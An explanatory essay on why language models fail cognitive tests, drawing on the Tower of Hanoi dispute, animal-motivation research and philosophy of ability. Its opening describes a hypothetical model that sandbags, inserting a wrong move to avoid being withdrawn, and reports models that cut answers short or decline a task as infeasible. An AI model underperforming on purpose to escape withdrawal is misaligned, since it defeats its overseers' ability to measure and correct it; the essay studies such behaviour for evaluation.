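# Motivation, refusal and sandbagging: how to interpret a language model's failure on a cognitive test

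## What a failed test can mean

Psychologists and computer scientists test large language models on reasoning, planning, grammar and social understanding, and many of the tests were first designed for children or animals. A model can have an ability and still give a wrong answer, a partial answer or none, so it is risky to treat a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability, as people usually do. Researchers who study animal behaviour face the same problem. A rat that does not run a maze may be unable to learn it, or may not be hungry. A language model does not get hungry, so the other possible explanations for its failure are different.

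In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks, ordered by size, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. Suppose a tester asks four models to list every move for ten disks, and a program that checks the lists gives each model a zero. Model A makes an illegal move within the first hundred on every run. Model B lists sixty correct moves, writes that the pattern continues, and stops. Model C replies that it will not write out a list that long. Model D could give the full solution, but its prompt mentions that the developers will withdraw any model that scores well, and it slips in a wrong move near the end.

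Model A's failure is an *inability* because it would fail even under the best conditions for showing the ability. Model B's is *unwillingness*, which here means that a model answers but uses less of its ability than it could, because of a trained disposition and without concealment. The word describes only behaviour, not feelings. Model C's reply is a *refusal*, an open decline of the task. A related behaviour is *abstention*, where the model attempts the task but withholds a definite answer, for example by saying that it does not know. Model D is *sandbagging*, which means strategically underperforming on an evaluation.

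To tell these cases apart, a tester has to look beyond the score and usually has to rerun the test with something changed. A tester can spot Model C's refusal by reading the transcript, but needs to get an attempt, perhaps by rewording the request, to learn whether the model could have solved the puzzle. If Model B completes the list once the prompt insists on all 1,023 moves, it already had the ability, because insisting gives no hint about how to solve the puzzle. Model A keeps failing after every such change. Model D is harder to identify because its output can look just like Model A's. If its errors vanish when the tester deletes the sentence about withdrawal, they were strategic. If they remain, the tester has learned less, because the model might have inferred the stakes from some other cue.

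### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers have argued over several of these explanations for failures on the same puzzle. In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of "reasoning models" such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer. The team ran each puzzle size 25 times per model. Accuracy fell as the number of disks rose, and reached zero beyond some threshold. Two further observations made the team suspect a real limit. Near the threshold, the models began to write less working as the puzzles grew, although most were far from using up their allowance of tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes text). And accuracy collapsed at about the same point even when the prompt included the solution procedure, so that the model had only to carry it out.

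Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that many of the zeros belonged to models behaving like Model B. In one replication, the models had broken off their lists "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the fifteen-disk solution, several models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This evidence is thin, because Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the program is a textbook exercise that may well have appeared in the models' training data. Writing it is also a different task from carrying it out by hand. Lawsen's own arithmetic rules out the simplest version of the objection. At ten tokens a move, an allowance of 64,000 tokens has room for twelve disks, yet most of the models collapsed before nine. A hard limit on length cannot explain that, though a disposition to keep answers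 short could.

A better test removed length as a factor. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Success still fell from about eight disks onward, so part of the failure does look like inability. Their results on River Crossing, a second puzzle from the Apple study, gave less reason to infer inability. Some of the original items had no solution, because a boat for three cannot bring six or more pairs across under the rules, so zeros on those items were not evidence about ability. On solvable items the model handled as many as a hundred pairs, though it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

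A model that fails through inability may not grasp the rule, or may grasp it but be unable to apply it thousands of times without a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the Hanoi task with randomly relabelled disks, to exclude memorised solutions, and found that the collapse in accuracy fits a build-up of small random errors. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens in a row right with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, that is about 37 per cent at p = 0.9999 and less than 0.005 per cent at p = 0.999. A model with p = 0.999 applies the rule correctly almost every time and still scores zero. Whether it counts as able depends on whether the test is meant to measure grasp of the rule or long, faultless execution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) showed that the right software around a model can solve the execution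 problem, using the same puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves.

Ordinary benchmarks also count different kinds of failure together. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, capped responses to mathematics problems at 2,048 tokens and found that 49 of 450 from Qwen models and 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models hit the cap before reaching a final answer. When they raised the cap to 8,192, all five DeepSeek responses reached an answer, and three were correct. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, used another model to sort failures on geometry and planning tasks by cause. One label, which covers open refusals as well as blank and unreadable output, accounted for 68 per cent of GPT-5.2's failures without tools and 44 per cent with them. On one item, a model called the problem computationally infeasible and returned nothing.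 The label's shares don't measure refusal alone, but they show how much of a failure rate can consist of something other than wrong answers.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists' standard term for the gap between an ability and a score is the distinction between competence and performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew it in 1965 in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, using *competence* for a speaker's knowledge of a language and *performance* for the use of it in actual situations. People who know their grammar still make false starts and lose their way in long sentences. Chomsky attributed such errors to causes irrelevant to grammar, including limits of memory, distractions and "shifts of attention and interest", so his original account already included something like motivation.

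Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to make the same distinction when they compare people with machines, as researchers who study infants do. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but poor motor control would produce the same behaviour. A fairer test is to show them an object that floats without support. They stare at it for longer, which suggests that they expected it to fall. A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but this might be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone saw a similar lack in the image-recognition networks of the time. On one problem that required judging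 whether two shapes were the same, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

Chomsky and Firestone both describe competence as knowledge, but whether a language model can know anything is disputed. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) therefore define performance and competence without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions, where nothing outside the tested ability interferes. They call such outside influences *auxiliary factors* and describe three kinds in language models.

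*Task demands* are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a tester can ask it which sentence is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The tester can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report 2024 experiments in which Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities directly often gives better results. Judging sentences on request is an additional skill, and some models that track grammar lack it. Unequal test conditions can also hide a model's ability. In one comparison on deeply nested sentences, people did better than the models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as people or better.

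*Limits on computation* restrict how much processing a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing any number of times before producing a word. The test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. Given the same sentence, the same model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

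*Interference between mechanisms* arises inside the model. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can develop a general method for solving the sums while they still hold memorised answers from earlier in training. The memorised answers keep disrupting the results until further training removes them. Millière and Rathkopf reject the objection that such a network's competence is just fragile, because researchers can isolate the working method from the process that disrupts it, which would be impossible if the method did not exist.

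A determined defender could blame every failure on some auxiliary factor, so that no result would ever count against a model. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf count a factor as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability under test and actually lowers performance. This test can be hard to apply. When models did badly on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked general skill at analogy, while Webb, Holyoak and Lu blamed the counting that a scrambled alphabet requires. People also have to count in these puzzles, and do so easily. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly argues that an isolated failure rarely overturns an attribution of ability that is otherwise warranted. The attribution must therefore first be supported by some success elsewhere.

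Millière and Rathkopf's main complaint is that researchers apply the distinction unevenly. Researchers look for memorised answers and shortcuts when a model passes a test, but tend to conclude that the ability is missing when it fails. In an earlier version of the article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) wrote that researchers studying language models use the distinction "almost exclusively" to question success, whereas psychologists who study people use it to question both success and failure. They suspect that researchers have a respectable reason, which is that they don't want to see human qualities in machines without good evidence. Millière and Rathkopf give no count of studies to support this generalisation, and there are exceptions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, writes mostly about scores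 that overstate models' abilities, but she also reports models that stated the right rule for a visual puzzle and then failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid.

Millière and Rathkopf mention motivation when they discuss animals, but none of their three kinds of auxiliary factor for language models covers a model that stops early, declines or errs on purpose. Interference comes closest, if a trained tendency to be brief or to refuse counts as a process that overrides a working method. Such tendencies come from how developers make a model.

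### How a model comes to answer

The first stage is pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large amount of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, the *weights*, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. After pretraining alone, a model continues documents, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as in an exam paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a model can fail a false-belief test, which checks for the understanding that other people may believe something untrue, only because it cannot reply in the required format, even though it gives the right ending a higher probability than the others. Pretraining also has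 lasting effects. Mitchell cites work in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unusual string of text than on an equivalent task where the answer was a common one.

In the next stage, instruction training, developers *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples are requests paired with good replies. Often people also compare pairs of replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model now treats a question as something to answer. It also develops habits of tone and length, and a tendency to refuse certain requests.

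In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of reasoning models do much of this training in mathematics and other formal subjects, where a program can check the answer.

Rewards for language models are only partly like rewards in animal experiments. An animal gets its reward during the test. As Firestone notes, rodents work for water, children for stickers, and adults for money or course credit, and an experimenter who doubts a subject's motivation can offer more or choose something the subject likes better. In an ordinary test of a language model, the weights stay fixed and a correct answer brings no reward. The model's rewards were numbers that a training procedure used earlier to change its weights, and they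 left it with dispositions that it brings to the test. Model B may stop after sixty moves because raters once preferred concise replies, even though a short answer scores zero on this test.

Animals also bring dispositions to a test, from evolution and earlier learning, so they differ from models mainly in what an experimenter can change during testing. With a rat, that includes its hunger and the size of the food pellet, while with a model it is the wording of the prompt and the space and tools for answering. The experimenter can also train the model further, but then a better score might mean that the training taught the ability. A tester can promise the model a reward in the prompt, but the promise is more text, and any effect it has depends on what training taught the model to do with such text.

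## How animal researchers separate motivation from ability

An animal's score on a behavioural test always depends on both ability and motivation, as Hånell and Marklund (2014) note in *Structured evaluation of rodent behavioral tests used in drug discovery research*. Testers usually make motivation so strong that each animal works near its limit, so that any remaining differences between animals should be differences in ability.

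### Hunger, fear and preferred rewards

Many laboratories use hunger to motivate animals. They restrict a rodent's food until it has lost 10 to 20 per cent of its body weight, after which it will work for a pellet. This rules out the simplest explanation for a failure, that the animal had just eaten, but it doesn't show that two animals are equally hungry. There is no common scale of hunger across species, so the psychologist M. E. Bitterman recommended testing each species over a range of hunger levels and rewards. Fear suppresses eating, so researchers may also have to let animals get used to the test arena first.

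Fear can also supply the motive. On the rotarod, a turning drum that speeds up, a mouse keeps walking to avoid falling off. Hånell and Marklund warn that fear may make an animal freeze or panic, and that stress can impair the thinking the test is meant to measure. An observer can easily mistake these effects for a lack of ability. *Factors Influencing Individual Variation in Farm Animal Cognition* (Bushby, Friel and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on learning by observation in which more Limousin heifers than Aubrac heifers mastered the task. The Aubrac heifers had spent more of their time trying to get out of the room.

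A food that the animal especially likes can partly replace hunger as a motivator. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) recounts an experiment by Elliott in which rats that found bran mash at the end of a maze ran faster than rats that found sunflower seeds. When Elliott switched the bran-mash rats to seeds on the tenth day, they became slower than the rats that had eaten seeds all along. A reward's effect therefore depends partly on what the animal expects. But *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on learning curves, describes trained rats that ran faster after an expected drink of water failed to appear. A tester who withdraws a reward may therefore raise or lower the animal's motivation.

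### Warm-up trials and checks on motivation

Before the real test, researchers often give animals easier trials that require the same actions. In *Development of visual-stimulus reversal learning-memory in mice is dependent on social interaction*, mildly hungry mice had to pass four stages of digging for sugar pellets, with more sawdust in the bowl each time, before they had to choose between two bowls that differed in the shade of the beads inside. A mouse that has passed can dig, isn't too afraid to dig and wants the pellets. If it then chooses the wrong bowl, clumsiness or lack of hunger is unlikely to explain the mistake. But passing doesn't guarantee that the mouse will still want sugar late in the test, and if researchers exclude animals that fail, the sample loses its slow and timid members.

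Warm-up trials don't always remove fear. Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and Range (2018), in *Dogs and wolves do not differ in their inhibitory control abilities*, put sausage in a transparent box, and 17 dogs and 12 wolves had to find the one open side to reach it. Each animal had first taken sausage from the same box six times with its walls covered. Some were still afraid to put their whole head inside, so the experimenter pulled the sausage out for them, and the team timed only how long each animal took to get its nose in. Earlier researchers had credited dogs with more self-control because wolves struggled more when people held them back from food. Brucks and colleagues point out that the wolves may instead have been less tolerant of frustration.

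Animals can also spend a long training period learning a response that doesn't suit them. Macaques take up to 25 months to learn to move a hand in time with a rhythm, and their movements still lag behind the beat. Henry, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *An ecological approach to measuring synchronization abilities across the animal kingdom*, suggest that eye movements would show the monkeys' sense of timing better. The monkeys' difficulty lay in the response the experimenters had chosen, so making them hungrier would not have helped.

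Some tests include a check on motivation. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) offered pheasant chicks a mealworm fixed to the jerking second hand of a clock, with a still worm at the front of the apparatus. They started timing when the chick ate the still worm. A chick that eats the still worm but leaves the moving one is willing to eat mealworms, so lack of appetite is probably not the reason, though the chick may be afraid of the moving worm. Where researchers can't build in such a check, they can sometimes measure motivation and correct for it statistically after the experiment (Janmaat, 2019, *What animals do not do or fail to find*), though the correction is limited by how well they measured motivation.

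### Tolman's unrewarded rats

These precautions make a failure easier to interpret, but they don't show that an animal had knowledge it wasn't using. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik did show this in 1930, by changing the reward partway through an experiment. Three groups of hungry rats ran a difficult maze once a day. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on.

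The third group caught up with the first almost immediately after a single meal in the maze on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well on day 12 as the rats that had eaten there every day, and Ormrod adds that they went on to do better. If rats learned only through reward, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and improved as gradually as the first group had.

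UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life* replots the errors by day. Around the seventh run, both unfed groups were making about 20 wrong turns, and the fed group was making fewer. On day 11, when the third group first got food, the two unfed groups still looked alike because the rats could not know about the food until they reached it. On day 12, the third group's errors dropped to roughly the fed group's level, while the rats that never got food were still making more than 15 wrong turns a run on days 13 to 15. These numbers are read from a graph of group averages, so the sudden gap between the two groups deserves more weight than the exact counts.

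The third group's errors dropped so fast that the rats must have learned the route before they found food in the maze. One meal could show them that the maze was worth running, but the first group had needed many rewarded runs to get its errors down that far. Tolman called learning that does not yet appear in behaviour *latent learning*. If he and Honzik had stopped on day 10, they would have seen two groups of apparently poor learners and could not have found out otherwise. Insisting that Model B write out every move tests it in the same way that the food tested the rats.

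Tolman also concluded that rats can learn without any reward, which is harder to establish. Ormrod notes that both unfed groups improved somewhat before any food appeared, although UCF Pressbooks describes them as wandering aimlessly. Something such as curiosity or the prospect of getting out may have drawn them towards the end of the maze. The experiment still shows that the rats had learned more than their earlier performance showed, whatever led them to learn.

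### When a reward hides what an animal knows

Food revealed what the rats had learned in Tolman's maze, but in other tasks a reward within reach can conceal what an animal has learned. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) trained 14 thirsty mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and to hold back after another. A typical day began with 200 to 300 ordinary trials. The team then removed the tube for 20 to 40 trials with the same tones before putting it back.

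A lick after the rewarded tone counts as a hit, and a lick after the other tone as a false alarm. Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, with the tube in place, the mice had a hit rate of 96 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 82 per cent, so they were licking after nearly every tone. With the tube removed, the hit rate was 93 per cent and the false-alarm rate fell to 19 per cent. When the tube came back, the false-alarm rate rose to 78 per cent. Neuroscience News' *Treats might mask animal intelligence* places this stage around days three to five of training, whereas mice need about two weeks to master the task with water present.

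Researchers often combine the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) in a measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the animal does not tell the tones apart. The mice's d′ averaged 0.40 before the team removed the tube, 2.46 without it and 0.53 after the team put it back.

The team followed seven of the mice through the whole of training. They needed an average of 4,728 trials to become experts when judged by the rewarded trials, but only 1,765 when judged by the unrewarded ones. The mice also differed less from each other on unrewarded trials, where they took between 1,348 and 2,332 trials, compared with between 2,187 and 8,838 on rewarded trials. Much of the apparent difference in learning speed was a difference in how the mice behaved with water in front of them. In the first 500 trials, removing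 the tube made the mice lick less, but they still did not reliably distinguish the tones.

To check whether the sight of the tube simply triggered licking, Kuchibhotla and colleagues had mice press a lever instead, and brought the tube out only to deliver the water. Without reward, false alarms still fell from 80 to 38 per cent, while hits fell only from 95 to 87 per cent. Six freely moving rats gave a similar result when they looked for food in a cup. On rewarded trials, they spent 61 per cent of the response period at the cup after the signal for food and 50 per cent after the signal for no food. On unrewarded trials, the figures were 70 and 31 per cent. Two ferrets also did better without reward.

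The mice may have had a good reason to lick at everything. A mouse that does so gets all the water on offer but wastes some licks, and Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated that this strategy earns the most reward early in training. It looks like a failure only by the experimenters' standard, which penalised wasted licks. The team also considers impulsiveness as a cause, since the mice responded faster when water was available.

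*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues, 2022) questions whether taking away the reward reveals hidden knowledge. The team asked 60 people to learn which of twelve unfamiliar objects called for a button press, with small wins and losses of money, and inserted blocks of trials without feedback. In those blocks d′ rose by 0.47, much as in the mice. But people pressed less often for both kinds of object, with hits falling by 8 percentage points and false alarms by 15. The team then fitted four mathematical models to the choices. In the best one, only a general bias towards pressing changed, while how strongly people's choices depended on what they had learned stayed the same.

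A change in bias can widen the gap between hits and false alarms because the curve that relates inclination to action is S-shaped. Suppose a person presses for 95 per cent of the right objects and 73 per cent of the wrong ones. If the natural log-odds of pressing then fall by 2 for every object, the rates become about 72 and 27 per cent. The gap roughly doubles, from 22 points to 45, with no change in what the person knows.

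Even on this account, the subject must already have the knowledge. If a person had learned nothing about the objects, an equal push would move the hit and false-alarm rates together and no gap would open. The dispute is over whether removing the reward gave the knowledge more influence over behaviour or only made the subject more cautious. Caution alone does not fit the mouse results well, because it should push both rates down equally, but on the log-odds scale the average hit rate fell by about 0.6 and the average false-alarm rate by about 3.0. Kuchibhotla and colleagues also found that a simple shift in the threshold for responding reproduced the learning curves less well than a change in the strength of inhibition. Testers of language models face a similar problem when a new prompt raises a score, because the prompt may only have changed how readily the model commits to an answer.

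The sight of food can also make an animal choose wrongly even when it has grasped the rule. In *Responses to quantity*, Boysen and Berntson (1995) let a chimpanzee point to one of two dishes holding different amounts of sweets, then gave the chosen dish to another chimpanzee, so the first had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger one. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount. When Arabic numerals replaced the sweets, chimpanzees that already knew numerals began pointing to the smaller number and so got the larger reward. When Boysen and Berntson put the sweets back, the chimpanzees pointed to the larger amount again.

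The chimpanzees could follow the rule when numerals replaced the sweets, but not with sweets in front of them. Whether their failure with sweets counts as a failure of ability depends on the purpose of the test. If the tester wants to know whether a chimpanzee can learn to choose the smaller amount, the attraction of the sweets is an auxiliary factor, and using numerals removes it. But a test of self-control is meant to measure whether the chimpanzee can resist that attraction, so numerals would make it too easy.

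### Rewards and marks that matter to the subject

The choice of reward can also reverse a comparison between species. People had long seemed far more patient than other animals, but studies of people often used money while studies of animals used food. Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, gave chimpanzees and human adults the same choice between two pieces of food now and six pieces after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited on 72 per cent of trials and the people on 19 per cent. People were more willing to wait when the reward was money.

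Adults can wait two minutes for a snack, but in the food trials a few extra pieces were probably not worth the time, since they could buy more food on the way home. We recognize this because we know from other evidence that people can wait. If the species had been unfamiliar, a tester who had seen only the food trials might well have reported a lack of self-control.

The mirror test offers no reward, so it relies on the animal's own interest. In the original 1970 version, the psychologist Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees. When they woke and saw themselves in a mirror, they touched the marks, which suggested that they recognised the image as their own. An animal that ignores the mark may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself and not mind the mark. Elephants, for example, regularly cover themselves in mud and dust, so they have little reason to care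 about a mark.

Kohda and colleagues tested this explanation in 2022 with the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. They gave 14 wrasse a brown mark on the throat that resembled a parasite. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks produced no scraping, so the species would have failed the test if the researchers had used only those colours. Researchers still disagree about whether scraping shows self-recognition, but the fish's failure to scrape at blue marks is weak evidence that they lack self-recognition.

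### Missing trials and missing animals

When an animal does nothing on a trial, the tester has to decide how to count it. Counting the trial as a failure treats a bored animal as an incapable one. Leaving it out can overstate the animal's ability if the animal tends to skip trials it finds hard. Repeating the trial later helps if the animal was only briefly distracted, but gives it extra exposure to the task.

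Brucks and colleagues ended a trial if the dog or wolf had not reached the sausage after 30 seconds. They also recorded how long it stayed within a metre of the box and how often it touched the walls, which made it possible to tell an animal that pawed at the plastic for half a minute from one that wandered off. This difference matters because the team's main measure of self-control was the number of touches, with fewer being better. An animal with no interest in sausage would touch nothing and get a perfect score, so low motivation can improve a result.

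When wild animals don't show a behaviour, field researchers often have little other evidence about whether they are capable of it. Janmaat (2019) reported that nobody had yet seen wild bonobos use tools to get food, although captive bonobos do. Captive animals have more spare time, more objects to handle and fewer predators to watch for. Researchers who studied only wild bonobos could have mistaken a lack of opportunity for a lack of ability.

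Results can also leave out whole animals. In the pheasant study, van Horik and colleagues hatched 200 chicks and let them enter the test arena voluntarily, twice a day for nearly seven weeks. Thirty-one birds took part in all 290 trials across nine tasks, and the team analysed only those. Every bird in the analysis had therefore been consistently willing to take part, which removes one explanation for a low score. However, the findings describe fewer than one in six of the birds.

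It isn't clear which way such a selection biases the results. Birds that readily enter a test arena may be bolder than the rest, and bolder animals don't consistently learn better or worse. Among the studies Bushby and colleagues review, bolder sticklebacks learned to tell colours apart faster than shy ones, while goats that were more exploratory and sociable did worse at telling images apart.

The selection also matters because van Horik and colleagues were testing whether a single general ability lies behind success on different tasks. If some birds had been keen and others indifferent, keenness could have raised or lowered all of a bird's scores together and been mistaken for general intelligence. Keeping only the birds that finished makes this less likely, though it may also have left birds too similar to detect a real general ability. The team found little consistency across tasks. When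 they analysed the tasks six at a time, only 14 of the 84 combinations produced a significant common factor.

### Effort in human intelligence tests

People often take intelligence tests with nothing at stake, so a low IQ score could partly reflect a lack of effort. The best-known evidence is *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011), which combined experiments that randomly assigned people to take a test with or without a material incentive, such as money. Across 46 samples with about 2,000 people, incentives raised scores by 0.64 of a standard deviation, or nearly 10 IQ points. The gain was much larger in groups that started with below-average scores (0.94 of a standard deviation) than in the others (0.26).

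The same article reports an attempt to measure motivation separately. Observers watched videos of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rated them for signs of low effort, such as hurrying or refusing to go on. The researchers then compared the ratings with how the boys' lives had gone by early adulthood. Once they took the ratings into account, IQ scores predicted outcomes less well, especially outside education. Such ratings are hard to interpret because a boy who can't solve the problems may lose interest for that reason.

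Some of the data behind the incentive figure are also in serious doubt. The combined experiments included work from the 1970s by Stephen Breuning, who had reported large gains among pupils in special-education classes. In 1988 Breuning pleaded guilty to federal charges over false research reports. The case concerned his drug research, not his work on incentives, but it is good reason to exclude his results. Those results came from low-scoring groups, where the estimated effect was largest, so the estimate for those groups is the most doubtful.

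In three randomised trials with about 1,200 adult volunteers, Bates and Gignac (2022, *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way*) found that offering money raised scores by roughly 0.17 of a standard deviation, or 2.5 IQ points. No single trial found a statistically significant effect, and larger payments did not produce larger gains. In three further studies with about 3,000 people, those who reported more effort scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.28. If the whole correlation came from effort raising scores, payment should have helped more, so part of it may exist because people try harder on problems they can solve.

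These experiments show better than the 2011 average how payment affects a typical adult volunteer. But people who sign up for a study have already agreed to make some effort, much like the 31 pheasants that kept coming back, so an incentive can help them less. The trials don't show how much it would help a schoolchild, or anyone else, who is reluctant to take the test.

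## What counts as a language model trying

Someone who blames a low IQ score on a lack of effort is claiming that the person would have scored higher by trying harder. Philosophers use the same idea in the *conditional analysis* of ability, which says that a person S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to. This seems a natural way to interpret a language model's failure too, because it separates a model that tries and fails from one that never tries. But it requires an account of trying, and a language model may not be the kind of thing that tries.

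### The conditional analysis and its main difficulty

David Hume wrote in 1748 that liberty is a power to act or not to act, as the will determines. G. E. Moore turned this idea into an explicit conditional in 1912, using the word "choose". *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) describes counterexamples to Moore's version: people do some things without choosing to, and choosing can itself disturb a skilled performance. By the early 1960s, P. H. Nowell-Smith and Bruce Aune were instead using "try", which in this literature usually means doing on purpose whatever one thinks is needed to succeed.

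Philosophers also distinguish general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. This player still has the general ability to serve, but only a player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve now. Testers usually want to know about general ability, and a single failure is weak evidence about that. A good golfer who tries and fails to sink an easy putt can still sink putts like it. In 2020 the philosopher Romy Jaster proposed that a person has the ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to.

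Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm raised a more serious objection in the 1960s. Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The conditional is true of him, since nothing would stop him from taking one if he chose to, but he is still unable to take one because he cannot bring himself to choose it. A model that training had left unable to attempt a task would be in much the same position.

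Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan tried to repair the analysis in 2017. In their version, S can do X if some action, which need not be X itself, is "practically available" to S and S would do X if S tried that action. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, describes a lift whose wires for the second and third floors are crossed. A passenger who tries to reach the second floor will end up on the third, but she can still get to the second because pressing the third-floor button is practically available to her. Taking one of the sweets may not be practically available to a person too phobic even to consider it.

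Kittle replies that people can have a phobia without knowing it. Such a person could consider the sweets, sensibly decide to take one, and still be unable to try. Kittle also thinks the analysis is circular. If trying is itself a way of acting, then asking whether a person can try is the same as asking whether the person can act, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain. Mandelkern and his co-authors never promised to explain ability without presupposing it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves their theory incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the sweet is available to one person and not to another.

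### Harding and Sharadin's version for models

Harding and Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they say a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They keep the quotation marks because they assume that current models are not agents.

Harding and Sharadin begin with the test itself, since "can add" is vague until someone decides what counts as adding. A tester needs a way of generating test items, which they call queries, and a condition for success on each one. Together these form an *operationalisation construct*. If the ability is adding positive two-digit whole numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if its output is 57. A poor choice of construct makes the test less informative. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether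 a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the tester shows him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his answers are informative only as far as Yuan vases resemble Ming ones.

The tester then has to turn the pair of numbers into text, for example "What is 23 + 34?". Harding and Sharadin treat this wording as a *background condition*, comparable to the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects the vases. They count as the model only the mathematical function, fixed by the architecture and the weights, that takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. The software that splits text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, any hidden instructions, content filters and tools are background conditions. They regard where they draw this boundary as a convention, and suggest that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all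 tests. Testers often change the prompt and the rule for picking tokens, so these fall outside the model.

A model can succeed at a task by coincidence. For this reason, Harding and Sharadin reject the definition of ability that they think most machine learning researchers work with, which is that a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under some set of background conditions. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. Real cases are harder to spot. The early language model BERT did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but in 2019 researchers found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples they had designed so that these shortcuts would fail.

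Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about what the output is aimed at. Write M for the model, φ for the ability and c for the operationalisation construct. Their definition is then:

Relative to c, a language model M is able to φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions B in which, reliably across the queries, M succeeds in φ-ing if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at φ-ing.

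The clause about explanation takes the place of a requirement that the model try. To apply it, Harding and Sharadin suggest checking whether the model's output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If a model is adding, its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". The answer doesn't have to be right, so a model can try and fail.

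A model that multiplied the numbers would pass both parts of this test. The tester therefore needs a change that separates the two explanations, such as replacing 23 and 34 with 22 and 35, which keeps the sum at 57 but lowers the product from 782 to 770. Harding and Sharadin point out more generally that ruling out a rival explanation requires inputs for which it predicts a different output.

In a full evaluation, the tester first chooses a test for whether the model is trying, then runs many queries under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that fails the test. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. The evidence gets weaker as the tester discards more outputs.

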